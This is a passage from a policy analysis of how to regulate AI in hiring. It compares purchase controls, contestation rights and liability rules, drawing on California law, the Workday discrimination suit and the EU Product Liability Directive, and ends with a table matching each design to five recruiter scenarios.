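A buyer can demand evidence before anyone uses a system. In California, the Department of Technology must keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, including those that state agencies have only proposed to buy, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence. Employment*. Officials can therefore ask questions about a proposed system while the agency can still refuse it or change the contract.

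The employer's contract could require the supplier to log which files the recruiters open, to announce any update that adds an AI feature, and to let inspectors insert seeded cases. In case B, where AI summarises the CVs, the contract could require the software to show the full CV beside each summary. In case D, it could require that declining a recommendation take no more clicks than approving it. An inspector can check all of this from the contract and a demonstration.

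Purchase controls don't cover free chatbots on private phones, because nobody signs a contract for them. They are more useful against large-scale AI use. Pasting 10,000 CVs a month into a chatbot by hand would take 83 hours at 30 seconds each, so an employer that wanted AI to process every application would probably buy software. The controls still wouldn't cover a recruiter who pastes in ten difficult cases.

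### Challenges and liability after the decision

A right to contest a decision brings in evidence that the employer may never have seen. The nurse whose summary omitted her specialist course knows that she took it. If she can ask a person to read her full CV, that person can find the omission without having to work out what the first recruiter was thinking. But the requests are not a random sample of rejections, so if ten out of 50 succeed, this does not mean that a fifth of all rejections were wrong.

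The right does little for people who do not know they have a reason to use it. The ICO acknowledges in its impact assessment that people often do not know when organisations use automated decision-making, and complaint systems fail for the same reason. Telling every applicant about the AI would help, but most would still be unable to tell whether their own summary was wrong.

In British law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a provision of the Data Protection Act, lets an authority withhold the usual information and rights if, for instance, they would obstruct an investigation. The authority must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, so the person is protected even if she does not know about the decision. An employer could likewise have someone reread a random sample of rejections each month, including those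 that nobody contested. It would be just as hard to verify that the rereading was meaningful, but the employer would have far fewer files to read, and an inspector fewer to check.

Liability for harm gives employers and suppliers a reason to prevent errors that no inspector will find. It can also apply regardless of which of them made the decision. Since October 2025, California's regulations have treated decisions made through automated systems as the employer's own actions, according to California Employment Law Report's *Automated decision systems*. An employer there cannot avoid a discrimination claim by blaming the software, so a court does not have to measure how much of the decision the recruiter made.

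Suppliers may be liable too. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and every one rejected him. He sued Workday, which replied that its software evaluates qualifications and that employers make the decisions. An earlier ruling accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because courts had held agents liable when employers delegated traditional hiring functions to them (*Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*). On 22 June 2026, a federal judge allowed claims under California civil rights law and federal disability law to proceed (Montgomery, 2026, *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*). One allegation is that the tools used gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

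The case also suggests that applicants can discover a problem by looking at many rejections together. Mobley could infer almost nothing from one, but 100 from companies with the same supplier looked like a pattern. Someone who applies for only two jobs will not have enough rejections to see a pattern.

European law gives rejected applicants less help. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, as Bonneville explains in *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, but kept a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products*, a court can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely and the product's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company must then rebut the presumption. This is another reversed burden of proof that would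 help an applicant who cannot examine the ranking software. However, the directive is meant for people who suffer physical injury or damage to property, according to Stone, Zogby and Castro in *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive*. A nurse who loses an interview would have to rely on other laws.

### Matching the designs to the five cases

The table applies each design to the employer with three recruiters. Outcome tests and broad coverage help most in cases B and C, where the AI can determine an outcome without issuing a rejection. In case D, a reversed burden adds evidence that outcome tests cannot provide. None of the designs reliably reveals a recruiter's private use of a chatbot.

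| Design | A. Spell-checker | B. Summaries | C. Ranking | D. One-click approval | E. Automatic rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rule | Not needed | Can reveal errors and disparities that the summaries cause | Tests who gets past the real cut-off | Tests the results, but not whether anyone read the files | Tests the results, but permits full automation |
| Reversed burden of proof | Not needed | Employer must show that recruiters used more than the summary | The 8,080 unread applications count as automated | Approvals without evidence of review count as automated | Adds little: the settings already show automation |
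| Broad coverage, graded duties | No duties, or a line in a register | Full duties, because the decision is about a job | Same duties as B | Same duties as B | Same duties as B |
| Reserved human procedure | Not needed | Interviewers prepare from the original CVs | Protects the 200 people interviewed, not the rest | AI-free reading on request | AI-free reading on request |
| Purchase controls | Little to gain | Full CV beside each summary | Log of the files that recruiters open | Declining as easy as approving | No letter without a person's instruction |
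| Contestation and liability | Not needed | Can expose an omission, if the applicant asks | Can expose a pattern across many applicants | Employer answers for the result despite the click | Employer answers for the result |
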